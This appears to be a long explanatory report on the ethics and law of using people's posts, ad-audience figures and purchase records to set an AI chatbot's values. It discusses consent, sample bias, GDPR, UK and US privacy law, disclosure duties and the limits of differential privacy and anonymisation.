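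Training a model on old posts is much less intrusive than arguing with people under a false identity. But projects that look for group values also commonly guess users' traits, such as ethnicity, from their posts, and this guessing needs its own justification. A user who posts about her rent and her commute hasn't told anyone her ethnicity. The Common Rule covers researchers who generate identifiable private information as well as those who collect it, so a builder who labels individual users with guessed traits has a weaker claim that the project has no human subjects.

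A company not covered by the Common Rule can borrow these five conditions, but the product team shouldn't apply them, because it would be judging the risk of its own project without independent review. A board under the rule has at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. Members with a conflicting interest can't take part in a review.

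### How broad a permission can be

The 2017 revision added *broad consent*, which is permission that people give in advance for a range of future uses that nobody has yet specified. It can cover data originally collected for something other than research, so a platform could in principle ask its users for it. A request for broad consent must describe:

- the types of research, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow
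- the data, whether others may receive it, and what kinds of institutions may use it
- how long the researchers may keep and use it, even if the answer is forever
- the foreseeable risks and benefits, and the right to refuse without penalty

If people won't be told about each study, a request for broad consent must also say so, and say that they might have refused some of the studies if asked. A board may not remove any of these elements. If someone refuses broad consent, a board cannot waive consent to let researchers use that person's identifiable records.

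A sentence like "we use your information to improve our services" would fail this test. A forum might instead write: "We may use your posts to train an AI system that gives advice in the style of this forum. Companies may buy the system. We will not tell you about each use, including uses you might have refused." Fewer people would agree to this, but those who did would have some idea of what they were agreeing to.

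Vague consent wording can permit research that participants didn't expect, as happened to the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. Beginning in 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from about 200 members, who understood that it was for studying the tribe's high rate of diabetes. The consent form referred more broadly to behavioral and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon. Members sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and return the blood. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the form was adequate.

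Removing the donors' names would not have prevented the harm, because the objectionable findings were about the Havasupai as a people. They affected members who had never given blood as much as those who had. Using a model to make claims about "Texan women" raises the same problem, and the women in Texas who sign a consent form can't consent for the rest.

Commercial research panels often rely on general permission. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, matched volunteers' web browsing with their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to measure whether people look up the brands a chatbot recommends. The volunteers had agreed to behavioral measurement under the panel company's terms, and Iannelli and Ai treated their project as covered by that agreement. They acknowledge that the combined records are more sensitive than either set alone. Volunteers might well expect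 research on shopping behavior, but they would be less likely to expect a builder to use the same records to decide what a chatbot should value, so the builder should ask for their consent again.

### What people understand when they agree

Consent requires that people understand the request and believe they can refuse. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023), surveyed 2,014 American adults about both in August and September 2022. Of those surveyed, 82% didn't know that the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, doesn't stop health apps from selling users' data to marketers, and 63% didn't know that an online store may legally charge people different prices depending on where they are. About 80% said they had little control over what marketers could learn about them online, and the same share agreed that what companies know about them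 could harm them.

Marketers say people only claim to care about privacy and willingly trade it for discounts. Turow and colleagues instead describe "resignation," in which people want control over their data but believe they can't have it. Counting clicks on "I agree" can't show which explanation is right, because a resigned person would click just as readily as someone who was happy with the terms.

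Turow and colleagues conclude that informed consent at scale is a myth. Their results are strong evidence against treating acceptance of a website's terms as consent, but weaker evidence against all requests for consent, because a person who knows nothing about HIPAA might still understand a short, clear question about one forum and one assistant. A builder can test whether people understand the request by asking a few dozen of them to explain it in their own words before sending it to everyone.

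People's expectations about research also differ from what researchers do. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Few had known that researchers might use their public tweets, and most thought researchers shouldn't do so without permission. Their views also depended on who was doing the research, what it was about and how the results would appear. The sample was small and did not represent all Twitter users, but the findings suggest people object less to research itself than to particular uses they were never told about.

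People seem more resistant to the use of their data for AI training. In 2025 the privacy group noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data to train AI. Noyb was in a dispute with Meta over this practice at the time, so a reviewer should check how the questions were worded. The survey asked about personal data in general, and people might object less to the use of a statistic such as a state's share of an ad's audience.

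Even a well-informed person can't foresee everything a model will do. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, call this the scope problem. In their example, a voice actor agrees to the use of her recordings for audiobooks, but a model trained on them could also make her voice endorse a politician. They also describe a temporality problem. People can't easily withdraw after training because their data has already influenced the model's parameters, and removing that influence may require retraining the model.

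The temporality problem is smaller for many value-sourcing projects than for the largest models. DGRO fine-tunes a small model, so a builder could retrain it from the original version every few months, leaving out the data of anyone who had withdrawn. The consent request should give the date of the next retraining and say that the old version will stay in use until then. The builder must also keep control of the data, because nobody can make strangers delete a record from a public dataset they have already downloaded, such as ALPHA's annotations.

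### Comparing the options

| Option | What it gives people | What it costs the data |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | A description of this project, and a choice before it starts | The most refusals and nonresponses, and often a skewed sample |
| Broad consent | A choice about a range of projects, but not about each one | Fewer repeat requests, but some later projects will fall outside the description |
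| Opt-out | A way to leave, for those who notice it | Few records, mostly from people who follow such matters closely |
| Notice | Information, but no choice except to stop using the service | Almost nothing, unless people start to post less openly |
| Waiver | An independent judgment on their behalf, and perhaps an explanation later | Nothing, if the board agrees |

The value of an opt-out depends on how many people know about it. If 2% of a forum's members opt out, the other 98% may be content or may never have seen the message. The builder can find out by asking a random sample of members whether they knew they had a choice. If most didn't, the opt-out has given them little more than a waiver would, and without the independent board's review.

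Notice is the weakest of these protections for people who depend on a service. Someone who relies on an eating-disorder forum for support at night can't easily move to another, because the people she knows use this one.

### What refusals do to the sample

Suppose a forum has 1,000 younger and 1,000 older members, and a builder asks all of them for permission to use their posts. The builder gets permission from 20% of the younger members and 60% of the older ones. The builder also wants to know how many members prefer blunt advice to gentle advice.

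| | Younger | Older | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Members who agree | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Share of the sample | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Members who prefer blunt advice | 70% | 40% | 55% |

If those who agree are typical of their age group, the raw sample gives 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 40 = 47.5%, which is too low because older members are overrepresented. The builder can fix this by *reweighting*, which means giving each younger member a weight of 2 and each older member a weight of 2/3, so that each group makes up half the total again. The estimate becomes 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55%, which is correct. The unequal weights reduce precision, so the 800 people give an estimate about as precise as an evenly balanced sample of 600 would.

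Suppose instead that the younger members who agree are unusual, and only 50% of them prefer blunt advice, compared with 75% of those who refuse. The figure for all younger members is still 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 75 = 70%. But the builder sees only the 50%, and reweighting gives 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 45%, ten points too low. The builder would wrongly conclude that most members prefer gentle advice, and couldn't detect the mistake from the sample because it has no data on the people who refused.

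The survey by Turow and colleagues has the same weakness. Of the 7,141 people invited to take it, 28.2% completed it, and the overall response rate was 4.5% counting people who never joined the panel. Turow and colleagues reweighted the results to match the population's known characteristics. If the people most worried about data collection were also the least willing to answer questions for a research company, the true level of concern is higher than the survey found.

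A builder can learn something about refusers without using their posts. For example, it can choose 100 of them at random, promise to keep their posts out of the training data, and offer to pay each one to answer a single question about blunt or gentle advice. Some will still refuse, but if those who answer differ sharply from the people who agreed at the start, the builder will know that reweighting has failed.

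Requiring consent can skew the sample, and a model trained on a skewed sample may serve the people who refused worse than one trained on everyone. This is a serious argument against requiring consent. But data collected without consent rarely covers everyone either. Ad audiences reflect advertisers' choices and forum posts come from the most active members, so the builder is usually choosing between two skewed samples. With a consent process, the builder can at least count how many people of each age refused.

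Refusing doesn't keep people out of the model's predictions, either. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that what a few people volunteer can reveal the same information about everyone who resembles them. Target could predict pregnancies because some customers had joined its baby registry and given their due dates. Its analysts looked at what those women bought, then searched for the same pattern among customers who had told the store nothing. In the forum, data from the 200 younger members who agree would similarly shape how the model treats the 800 who refused.

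A person's consent can therefore justify using their own posts, but not the conclusions a builder draws about other people. Making the request clearer or getting more people to agree doesn't change this. Some scholars propose also seeking agreement from a group's representatives, which raises the separate problem of who can speak for the group.

### Does learning from behavior avoid the problem?

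Gerard and Volkova write that using signals such as upvotes avoids the pitfalls of asking people to label examples, including "consent issues and potential re-traumatization." They have a good point about trauma, because a builder who learns from existing posts doesn't have to show people with eating disorders hundreds of pairs of replies, some of them harmful, and ask which is better.

A builder who reuses existing posts still has to consider consent. When the builder asks someone to label examples, she has to agree to a new task. Using her posts also affects her, and the only difference is that the builder can do it without her noticing. Gerard and Volkova themselves don't treat acceptance as consent. For any deployment, they call for openness about data use, and for feedback and opt-outs where feasible. In sensitive settings such as mental health forums, they also want consultation beforehand.

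A builder can ask for consent and still keep the benefit of their method. They could send members a short request to use their past posts, without asking them to label anything or read anything distressing. The software would then compare new replies only with the accepted posts of members who had agreed. If a conversation had too few of these posts nearby, the builder could leave it out of the training instead of filling the gap with posts from people who hadn't answered.

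### Would people trade their data for a say?

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has proposed a bargain that could give people a reason to consent. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he describes a future AI that learns a detailed model of every person and predicts how much each would like a possible outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then chooses actions by combining these predictions, giving everyone's values equal weight. Hibbard concedes that this would be very intrusive, so he suggests an open contract in which people agree to be modeled and, in return, the AI takes their values into account.

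This is a better offer than the people in ALPHA's data received, because people would at least be told what they were giving up and what they would get in return.

The difficulty is what happens to people who decline. Hibbard suggests two levels of opting out. At the first, a person doesn't talk with the AI's agents, but the AI still observes and models her, perhaps less accurately. At the second, the AI observes her only incidentally, such as when she talks to someone it is watching, and doesn't model her values. She then has no direct influence on its actions, and Hibbard says her only protection would be other people's compassion.

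At the first level, she has no real way to refuse being modeled, and at the second, she is punished for refusing. Under the Common Rule, researchers must tell subjects that they will not lose any benefit to which they are otherwise entitled if they refuse. Whether Hibbard's bargain meets that standard depends on whether people are already entitled to have their interests counted. They may not be if the system is one chatbot among many, and a person who declines can use another product. They surely are if the system makes decisions affecting everyone, and people would agree because they had no acceptable alternative.

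Hibbard also supports his proposal by pointing out that companies already collect much of their data with the consent of the people they profile. Turow and colleagues' results undercut that comparison, because most people who accept those terms don't know the rules and don't believe they have control. A builder could offer better terms by letting people influence the model without handing over their data. Someone who doesn't want her posts or clicks in the model could instead answer a short questionnaire about what she wants from it, and her answers would count as much as anyone else's behavior.

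### Matching the consent to the use

The county health office wants a rough estimate of older residents' opinions. If its data identifies nobody and it uses the estimate only to plan a survey, it doesn't need each resident's consent. A public notice and a check by someone outside the office are enough.

Someone building an assistant for a closed forum should get specific consent from each member whose posts will be used in training. For an open forum, a prominent notice and a working opt-out might be enough for ordinary subjects such as cooking, but not for eating disorders, where exposure could seriously harm members. In either case, the builder should tell members about the plan before collecting anything, because an opt-out offered after training can't take effect until the model is retrained.

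Using behavioral data to set a chatbot's defaults calls for specific consent, because people would have the least reason to expect that use. ALPHA's builders could not have obtained this consent from the audiences in their data, because only Meta knows who those people are. A builder could instead train on the records of paid volunteers, like those needed to check whether behavior and opinions correlate in individuals. The volunteers would supply far fewer than 50 million examples, but they would know what the project was for.

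## Checking what the law allows

Data protection law treats ALPHA's percentages very differently from records of individual people, even when a developer infers the same values from both. Another developer, for example, might buy a year of loyalty-card records covering 200,000 shoppers from a supermarket chain. The chain would have replaced the names with codes but kept each person's purchases together, including medicines. The developer would use the records to learn how much people in each region value thrift or the environment, and set a chatbot's defaults accordingly.

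The main statute in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers organizations established in the EU, and others that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behavior. ALPHA's ads reached Americans, so the GDPR would matter mainly if a European organization used the data, or if ALPHA's builders added European audiences, as they plan to.

### When a group total counts as anonymous

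The GDPR applies only to *personal data*, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators who enforce the GDPR, issued draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which state that the same data may be anonymous for one organization and not for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this approach to the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, a case in which an EU banking agency had sent coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no key to the codes. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identifying someone doesn't have to be zero, but Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) notes that it must be insignificant in practice.

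The supermarket's codes probably don't meet that standard. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2015 that the dates and shops of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of the 1.1 million customers in a set of card records. Anyone who knew where a neighbor had shopped on four days could probably find her in the data.

Totals are safer, but they can still expose someone. In an example from the draft guidelines, described by the law firm Freshfields, a company publishes that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total. Internal reports show that five of them earn €480,000 together, so the sixth must earn €70,000. ALPHA's figures are harder to trace to a person because only Meta knows which accounts an ad reached. But if an ad reached 800 accounts, a share of 0.125% is one person, so a builder should leave out ads that reached very few accounts or merge their smallest groups.

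The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep public ad archives that contain no personal data about the people the ads reached. The audience figures in a compliant archive should therefore fall outside the GDPR. But a candidate's name and campaign message in an ad are personal data about his political opinions, so a builder needs a lawful basis for using them even though the candidate made those opinions public.

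A model trained on purchase records raises the same question. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Before accepting that a model is anonymous, a regulator has to check that nobody could, with reasonable means, extract people's data from it or get the data by asking it questions. The supermarket developer would need evidence from tests, such as attempts to make the model repeat a shopper's purchases.

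### Reusing personal data for a new purpose

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out *purpose limitation*. An organization must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Unless people consent to the new use or a law permits it, Article 6(4) tells the organization to consider five factors. For the loyalty-card project, they come out roughly like this:

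- **The link between the purposes.** Rewarding regular customers has little to do with setting a chatbot's defaults.
- **The context of collection.** Shoppers dealt with a supermarket and had no relationship with an AI developer.
- **The nature of the data.** The records include medicines.
- **The possible consequences.** A chatbot could make wrong assumptions about people in a region, though the effect on any one shopper is probably small.
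- **Safeguards.** The chain removed the names, which helps, but left each shopper's history intact.

The GDPR doesn't assign fixed weights to these factors, and the EDPB's 2024 opinion leaves it to national regulators to apply them. I think this project would fail, mainly because of the first two.

The developer also needs a *legal basis*, such as consent or *legitimate interest*. The 2024 opinion describes three steps for relying on legitimate interest. First, the developer needs a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, and building a conversational assistant can be one. Second, the processing must be necessary, which means there is no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. Third, the shoppers' interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's interest. The second step is a serious obstacle because the developer could ask the supermarket for regional totals or pay volunteers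 for their records. The third depends partly on what shoppers could reasonably expect, so a survey of their expectations would also be useful legal evidence.

The GDPR makes it easier to reuse data for research. It presumes that reuse for scientific research or statistics is compatible with the original purpose, provided the organization has suitable safeguards. EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), also a draft, confirms that researchers can skip the five-factor test but still need a legal basis. Commercial research can qualify. The EDPB lists six factors for judging whether work is scientific research. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026), they include a methodical approach and adherence to ethical standards. A project that meets all six is presumed to be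 research; otherwise, the organization has to justify calling it that.

A published study of whether purchases predict survey answers could well qualify for the research exception. The exception doesn't cover selling a chatbot built on the results, even if scientists write the code. The provision for statistics is limited in a similar way. According to the GDPR's preamble, statistical results must be aggregate data, and nobody may use them to support decisions about a particular person. The county health office's estimate of demand for evening clinics meets both conditions. A chatbot fails the second if it changes its advice to a user based on a guess that they come from a thrifty region.

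### When an inference counts as sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of personal data that reveals, among other things, someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions. A project that looks for values often looks for this information. Three rulings of the EU Court of Justice establish that an organization can break the prohibition even if it doesn't record this information directly.

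Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded environmental organization to declare his interests, including information about his partner, for publication online. The court held that publishing data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, counts as processing sensitive data.

Case C-252/21, from 2023, arose when Germany's competition authority restricted Meta from combining Facebook accounts with records of what users did on other websites. The court held that when someone uses a site or app related to a sensitive category, collecting that activity and linking it to their account counts as processing sensitive data if it can reveal information in that category. It doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether Meta wanted it. There is an exception for data that people have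 "manifestly made public", but the court held that clicking "like" or "share" qualifies only if the user had chosen, through settings and with full knowledge, to show the activity to an unlimited number of people.

Case C-21/23, from 2024, is the closest to the loyalty-card project. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued him. The court held that the order details were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. It required only a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer.

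So the supermarket's medicine sales are health data about any shopper who remains identifiable. They also affect the rest of the records. The 2024 opinion quotes the Meta ruling, in which the court said that if an organization collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set. Removing medicine purchases before selling the data would help, but purchases of baby food, alcohol and halal meat also allow sensitive inferences about shoppers.

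For DGRO, posts about eating disorders are health data if their authors are identifiable. Under the EDPB's research guidelines, people can manifestly make such data public on social media. But the 2024 opinion cites an earlier EDPB warning that being able to read something online doesn't prove its author meant to publish it to everyone. As under the Common Rule, a builder has a stronger argument for using posts from an open Reddit page than from a forum that approves its members.

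The court hasn't said how probable an inference must be. In the carbon tax example, people who engaged with an ad were barely more likely than others to favor the tax, so it would be odd to say that engaging with the ad reveals an opinion. But if the developer labeled each of those people "favors carbon tax", the label would be a statement about that person's politics, and the developer couldn't defend it by pointing out that it was wrong for nearly half of them.

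### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21, 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new Article 88bis that would expressly let organizations rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop or operate AI. The GDPR changes are not yet law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, with negotiations to follow. A separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July.

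In June, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the presidency leading the talks, argued that naming AI in such an article could create a special regime for it and prejudge the balancing of interests. The October text includes the article anyway. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the result a "digital expropriation" under which AI companies' interests would generally prevail. The wording doesn't require that outcome, since legitimate interest normally involves weighing people's rights and Rudl reports that people would keep a right to object. But a company would certainly cite the article to argue that the balance favors it. The loyalty-card developer would probably still have to pass the compatibility test, because a legal basis doesn't replace that test.

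Two other changes could matter more for value sourcing. One, described in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, is an exception that would allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. The other is a legal definition of scientific research. The Commission's version includes technological development and allows a commercial aim. Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026) reports that the two members of Parliament in charge of the file propose opposing definitions, one based on the usual template for research and development and the other limited to autonomous work in the public interest. Some members want to say explicitly that training AI can be research, and others want to say that it can't. A business paper published by SP ČR (2026), a Czech industry federation, objects that a Council draft would effectively keep companies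 from using the research exception.

The Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, so its text would give the supermarket's coded records no new exemption.

### Commercial research in the United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended it. Most of the changes to data protection took effect in February 2026. The act settles how to define scientific research, a question that still divides the European Parliament. The definition covers "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether public or private, commercial or not, and includes technological development that meets the same test. The act also lets people give broad consent to an area of research.

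Reuse for research is compatible with the original purpose if the organization follows the act's safeguards. These forbid research likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress and, outside approved medical research, using the data to make decisions about particular people. If the supermarket originally relied on its customers' consent, the research exception is no longer enough to make the new purpose compatible, so the developer would normally have to ask customers for consent again.

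A British lab could therefore study the loyalty-card records more confidently than a German lab could, though it would still need a legal basis and an exception to cover the medicine purchases. This advantage largely ends when the model goes on sale, because a company would struggle to describe a chatbot's everyday advice as research, and adapting that advice to individual users comes close to the decisions that the safeguards exclude.

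### Ad auctions, state laws and free speech in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive practices, and its closest case to value sourcing concerns Mobilewalla, a data broker. When an app auctions advertising space, it sends bidders information about the person who will see the ad, sometimes including her location. According to the FTC's complaint, Mobilewalla kept this information even when it lost the auction. From auctions and other suppliers, it gathered more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020. It used location data to build audiences such as pregnant women and to study the racial makeup of protesters.

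The FTC announced a settlement with Mobilewalla in December 2024 and made it final the following month. For the first time, the agency treated collecting data from ad auctions for purposes other than taking part in them as an unfair practice in itself. The order forbids Mobilewalla to collect or keep auction data for such purposes.

ALPHA's figures also result from ad auctions, but they are published totals, not records of individuals. The case would be a much better precedent against a builder who bid in auctions to collect people's reactions. Even then, the order binds only one company, and no court tested the theory. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair weeks after the announcement, objected to the claim that sorting people by sensitive traits was itself unfair. In his view, the FTC Act doesn't restrict what someone infers from lawfully acquired data.

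The agency can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. A builder who trains on improperly obtained purchase records risks losing the model along with the records.

About twenty states have general privacy laws, and several cover inferences. California's definition of personal information includes inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences, behavior and attitudes, which closely describes value sourcing from individual records. The definition excludes "aggregate consumer information", meaning information about a group that nobody can reasonably link to a person or household. California's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs but not political opinions. Colorado's rules require consent for many sensitive inferences, and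 Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data. Washington's health privacy law covers health information that a company infers from other data, so it would apply to a retailer that predicted pregnancies, as Target did.

States can't restrict the use of data however they like. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs if the buyer would use them for marketing. Researchers and others could still obtain the same records, and the court held that the law burdened speech based on its content and the identity of the speaker. Justice Kennedy's opinion suggested that Vermont would have had a better case if it had allowed disclosure in only a few narrow circumstances, as the federal health privacy law does.

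A state law that barred AI companies, but not marketers or pollsters, from learning values from purchases would invite the same objection. A general rule requiring consent for any new use of purchase records would be easier to defend. *Sorrell* doesn't settle either case, partly because the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether training a model is speech.

### What builders have to disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that release general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. Companies must report their use of public datasets, data obtained privately from third parties, scraped websites and synthetic data.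 They must also state whether they used people's chats with their models or data from their other services.

It doesn't require companies to say what each source was for. A company could report that it used data from its social network without revealing whether it did so to teach the model grammar or attitudes to family duty.

Many value-sourcing projects wouldn't have to file a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used for the original training. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of words. If each of ALPHA's 50 million examples averaged 500 tokens (an assumed figure), the fine-tuning would use 25 billion tokens, a little over 1% of Llama 2's total. A small amount of training can change a model's values, so a threshold based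 on computing power is poorly suited to these projects.

California's training data law, AB 2013, applies more widely. Since January 1, 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system has had to publish a description of its training data. The duty also covers substantial modifications such as fine-tuning. The developer must name the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and state when they were collected and whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information. The developer of a public chatbot trained on ALPHA would very likely have to disclose aggregate consumer information, since the figures show how many of an ad's viewers were Californian. Reviewers outside California can ask for the same description.

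### The two projects compared

| Question | Ad totals, as in ALPHA | Loyalty-card records |
|---|---|---|
| Is it personal data in the EU or UK? | Probably not for audiences. Yes for candidates named in the ads | Yes, if the developer could realistically identify shoppers |
| Must the new purpose be compatible? | Not for audience figures | Yes. Genuine research can qualify, but a commercial chatbot probably fails |
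| Is it sensitive? | Not about any audience member | Medicines are, and perhaps the whole set |
| Do US state privacy laws apply? | Mostly not, because the figures are aggregate | Often, including to inferences about a shopper's attitudes |
| Must a public chatbot disclose it in California? | Yes | Yes |

The loyalty-card developer could avoid most of these duties, and need far less permission, by asking the supermarket for regional totals. The supermarket would then have to justify producing them, and the exception for statistics might help it do so. But the developer could no longer check whether purchases and opinions are related in individuals. Developers therefore have a legal incentive to use the kind of data that is weakest as evidence of what any one person values.

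### What the law leaves open about group values

Suppose both projects teach a chatbot that women in Texas value self-reliance. The GDPR covers information only if it relates to a person and somebody can identify that person. This claim identifies none of the millions of women it describes, so it fails the second requirement even if it meets the first. On the first, E+H, an Austrian law firm, points out that information can relate to people through its purpose or effect as well as its content, and that aggregate information may relate to individual members of a group.

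The legal position changes when the chatbot applies the claim to a particular person. If it records in a user's account that she is a Texan woman who probably opposes welfare spending, the entry is personal data, and in the EU it counts as data about her political opinions even if it is wrong. If the chatbot recommends a payday loan before public assistance but never records the assumption, it is much less clear what a regulator would examine. The three EU rulings all concerned information about particular people, and none dealt with an assumption hidden in a model's parameters. A default that affects every user equally is even harder to challenge because it doesn't single anyone out.

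Training a model unlawfully may not make its later use unlawful either. The EDPB's 2024 opinion considers a developer who breaks the GDPR in training and then makes the model anonymous. The EDPB says the GDPR wouldn't apply to running that model if doing so involves no personal data. A regulator could still punish the developer for the training, but the supermarket's customers would have no further claim under the GDPR over what the model had learned about their region.

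Discrimination law protects groups, but mainly in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. It doesn't cover a chatbot's slanted answer to someone asking whether to lend money to a brother. The GDPR gives rights to individuals, so a woman in Texas with no Facebook account and no loyalty card has no record to inspect, correct or delete, even if a chatbot tells her neighbors what women like her believe.

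## Assessing what group inferences do to the people described

In their preprint, Bhattacharyya and colleagues defend their use of Meta's archive by saying that it has no identifying information "such as names, addresses, or contacts of individuals." This protects the people who saw the ads. Nobody can use ALPHA to find out which ads a particular woman in Texas saw, or to steal her identity. Someone with the whole dataset would learn no more about her than they could from a table of statistics on Texan women.

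ALPHA is meant to teach a model what groups such as Texan women respond to, which doesn't require names. Leaving names out therefore doesn't limit what the model can conclude about the group, or what it may assume about a user who mentions that she is a woman from Texas.

### What differential privacy leaves exposed

A developer with individual records, such as the supermarket's loyalty-card data, can offer a stronger version of the same defense. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that the result of an analysis hardly depends on any one person's record. An analysis M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S,

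Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding a shopper's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

Analysts usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise. Suppose 60,000 of a region's 100,000 shoppers mostly buy the cheapest brand. One shopper can change that count by at most 1, so if the privacy parameter ε is 0.1, noise with an average size of 1 ÷ ε, or 10, is enough. The analyst might publish 60,012. Nobody could tell from that figure whether a particular shopper was in the count, but the region's share would still be 60.0%, and a developer could still teach a chatbot that people there value thrift.

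The method is meant to work this way, because its inventors wanted researchers to be able to learn about populations. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors, often gives the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that reads it may raise a smoker's premium whether or not he took part. *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) quotes her warning that what is learned from a statistical database can harm people who aren't in it. The paper adds that privacy techniques sometimes make a model better at capturing general patterns, which a company needs to make guesses about new people.

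A reviewer should therefore accept differential privacy as an answer to whether someone could extract a shopper's record from the model, but not as an answer to what the model will infer about the next shopper.

### Inferring what people never disclosed

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict traits that many people keep private. Given one person from each category, the model could tell a gay man from a straight man 88% of the time, and a Democrat from a Republican 85% of the time. This is easier than judging one person alone, especially when a trait is rare. Few of the clues were obvious, as fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay group.

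That study needed thousands of volunteers who had stated their traits. A general-purpose language model can make similar guesses without being trained on such data. Yew and colleagues give an example from earlier research in which someone complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". A model could infer that the writer probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

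In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to guess the traits of 891 Australian volunteers using only descriptions of the ads each had seen on Facebook between 2021 and 2023. The model got gender right about three quarters of the time but did no better than chance on income. It picked the right one of seven age brackets 41% of the time, twice as often as it would have by always choosing the most common bracket.

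Chen and colleagues also report large gains on education and party preference, but these are gains over guesses based on national figures, and the volunteers were not typical Australians. Some 37% of them preferred the Labor Party, so guessing "Labor" for everyone would have been right nearly as often as the model, which scored about 41%. Guessing a bachelor's degree for everyone would have come similarly close on education. The ads people see clearly reveal something about their age and gender, but this study is weaker evidence that those ads reveal their politics.

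ALPHA's training could help someone guess a person's traits from a record of the ads that person saw, because one of its exercises is naming the group an ad reached best. A reviewer can ask the builder to test whether the trained model guesses traits from such records better than the original model did.

People don't always mind these inferences. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. The participants were more curious than distressed. They were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or was used in a way they hadn't expected. They were also much less willing to let advertisers use the inferences than to let the chatbot's provider use them. The study was small, and people who already tell ChatGPT about their lives may be unusually relaxed about such inferences.

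In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) asked 400 students about AI systems that infer personal data to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose job candidates. When a system used demographics or personality, the students expected it to stereotype, discriminate or manipulate. They were much less inclined to call such data inherently private. Women, older students and students who weren't white were generally more worried. If people fear what others will do with an inference more than they fear losing a secret, a builder can't reassure them just by removing names.

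### Errors that fall unevenly

A chatbot has to infer that a user is a Texan woman before it can apply a generalization about Texan women to her. Researchers use the term *demographic inference* both for working out someone's group from data and for deriving their traits or views from their group. If the chatbot gets the group wrong, it gives the user advice meant for someone else.

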